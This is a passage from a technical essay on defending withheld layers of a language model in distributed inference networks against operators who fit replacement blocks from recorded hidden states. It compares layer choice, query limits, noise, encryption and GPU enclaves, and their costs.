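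Withholding layers that are hard to imitate, such as a block whose input and output states differ a lot, adds no delay. The owner has to run the withheld layers for every customer, whichever layers it chooses. If it withholds seven of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers, it has to do roughly a fifth of the computing.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Archilles' Heel in Semi-open LLMs*, argue for hiding the bottom layers, the ones nearest the input. In models with some public and some closed layers, they find that hiding the bottom layers resists recovery attacks better than hiding the top ones. Those attacks train a replacement on the model's answers, so the result doesn't settle which layers are safest from an operator who has boundary pairs. Early layers could also be the easiest to replace with layers from another model, since they were the most interchangeable in the stitching experiments on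 image networks.

The ends of the model have a different advantage, because they are the only places where an owner can keep one boundary completely private. If the owner withholds another layer in the middle, the boundary moves, but somebody else sees the new one.

If the owner withholds the last layers and the output matrix, $X_\text{post}$ never leaves the owner's machines. The operator sees only the model's answers, and if the owner returns just the chosen token, each position provides one correct token to train on instead of 4,096 target values. No experiment here measures how much more training the reconstruction would then require.

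Withholding the first layers and the embeddings hides $X_\text{pre}$, but this protects less than it seems to because the operator may still know the text, which fully determines the hidden states. It does stop the operator from sending the block arbitrary vectors, and for Llama-3.1-8B it adds about 0.5 billion embedding weights for the operator to learn. But the owner then has to receive every user's text, which would defeat the purpose of a network that promises users privacy.

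Encrypting the links between stages is much simpler and stops anyone who only relays data, such as the client in Petals, from reading the hidden states. But if only the next server could decrypt them, the client's saved copies would be useless when that server failed, and the network would need another way to recover.

### Limiting traffic and adding noise

A traffic limit strict enough to prevent a matrix fit would make the service useless, since two long prompts can satisfy the rank condition. A looser limit could slow the training of a larger replacement. If each account could use a million tokens a month, one account would need 33 months to collect the roughly 33 million that LLM-Streamline used, but 33 accounts could collect them in a month. Account limits also don't affect an operator who runs the neighbouring stages and records other people's traffic.

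*VMask* (2025) shows that a limit can work when several organisations train a model together. It protects private labels by hiding some of the layers from the other participants. It keeps each batch of data smaller than one of a hidden linear layer's dimensions, so an attacker has fewer equations than unknowns. This presumably depends on the weights changing after each batch. A finished model's weights stay the same, so an operator can combine the equations from as many batches as they like.

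*SVIP* (2024), a method for checking that a provider has run the promised language model, deals with accumulated data differently. A cheating provider could train a small network to fake the expected results, so *SVIP* switches to a new secret after a set number of queries, which makes data collected under the old one much less useful. A withheld block has no such secret to replace. The owner can change the block's coordinates, but changing what it computes would change the model's answers.

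Li and colleagues report that early attempts to protect weights by limiting queries were insufficient once attackers had enough queries. *SLIP* (2024) calls both query limits and added noise ad hoc, and says that no rigorous protection against reconstruction from inputs and outputs is known.

Adding random noise to the leaving states harms customers more than it harms an operator fitting a matrix. Each customer's request receives all of the noise, while least squares averages it over many tokens. By the same textbook approximation as before, a matrix fitted to 65,536 independent pairs has an added error of about 7% of the noise variance, which falls to about 0.4% with a million pairs. A larger replacement has more weights and needs more pairs to average out the noise, but the operator can usually keep recording.

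*Hidden No More* describes an attack that recovers users' prompts from hidden states with nearly perfect accuracy. The attack remained effective against several defences based on noise and reordering. The attacker knows the model's weights and wants the text, so the result doesn't carry over to stealing weights, but it does suggest that hidden states can stay informative after a fair amount of distortion.

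### Encrypted and enclave execution

Encryption can let a participant compute on hidden states without being able to read them. As long as someone else holds the keys, a participant who runs both neighbouring stages still can't read the activations on either side of the boundary. Belikov and Fedotov (2026), in *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)*, say that such methods typically make inference more than 100 times slower. At 100 times slower, a network that normally produces six tokens per second would take about 17 seconds to produce one. Their own lighter method hides the hidden states from an untrusted GPU, but it aims to protect users' data, not the weights.

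*SLIP* splits the weights of only a few critical layers between a trusted machine and an untrusted one, and leaves the other layers entirely to the untrusted machine. Its protocol aims to reveal nothing about the trusted part except what the model's inputs and outputs reveal. That exception matters for a withheld block because boundary pairs are the block's inputs and outputs. Hiding the weights, even perfectly, doesn't prevent an operator who can record these pairs from fitting a replacement block to them.

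The same problem arises with an enclave that contains only the withheld block. The enclave stops the operator from copying the weights, but the hidden states become readable as soon as they reach an ordinary machine. To prevent this, the neighbouring stages and any others that would reveal the same states have to run in enclaves too, with encrypted links between them.

Newer GPUs can do this without a slow split between two processors. *Your Model Is Leaking* (2026) recommends the confidential-computing mode of NVIDIA's H100, which encrypts the GPU's memory. It gives an overhead of 5% to 15% but does not measure it. Even 15% is tiny compared with the overhead of encrypted calculation, but participants need GPUs that support the feature, such as NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell generations. This would probably exclude many of the home computers that volunteer networks rely on. The owner also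 has to trust the manufacturer and accept the risk of attacks on the hardware.
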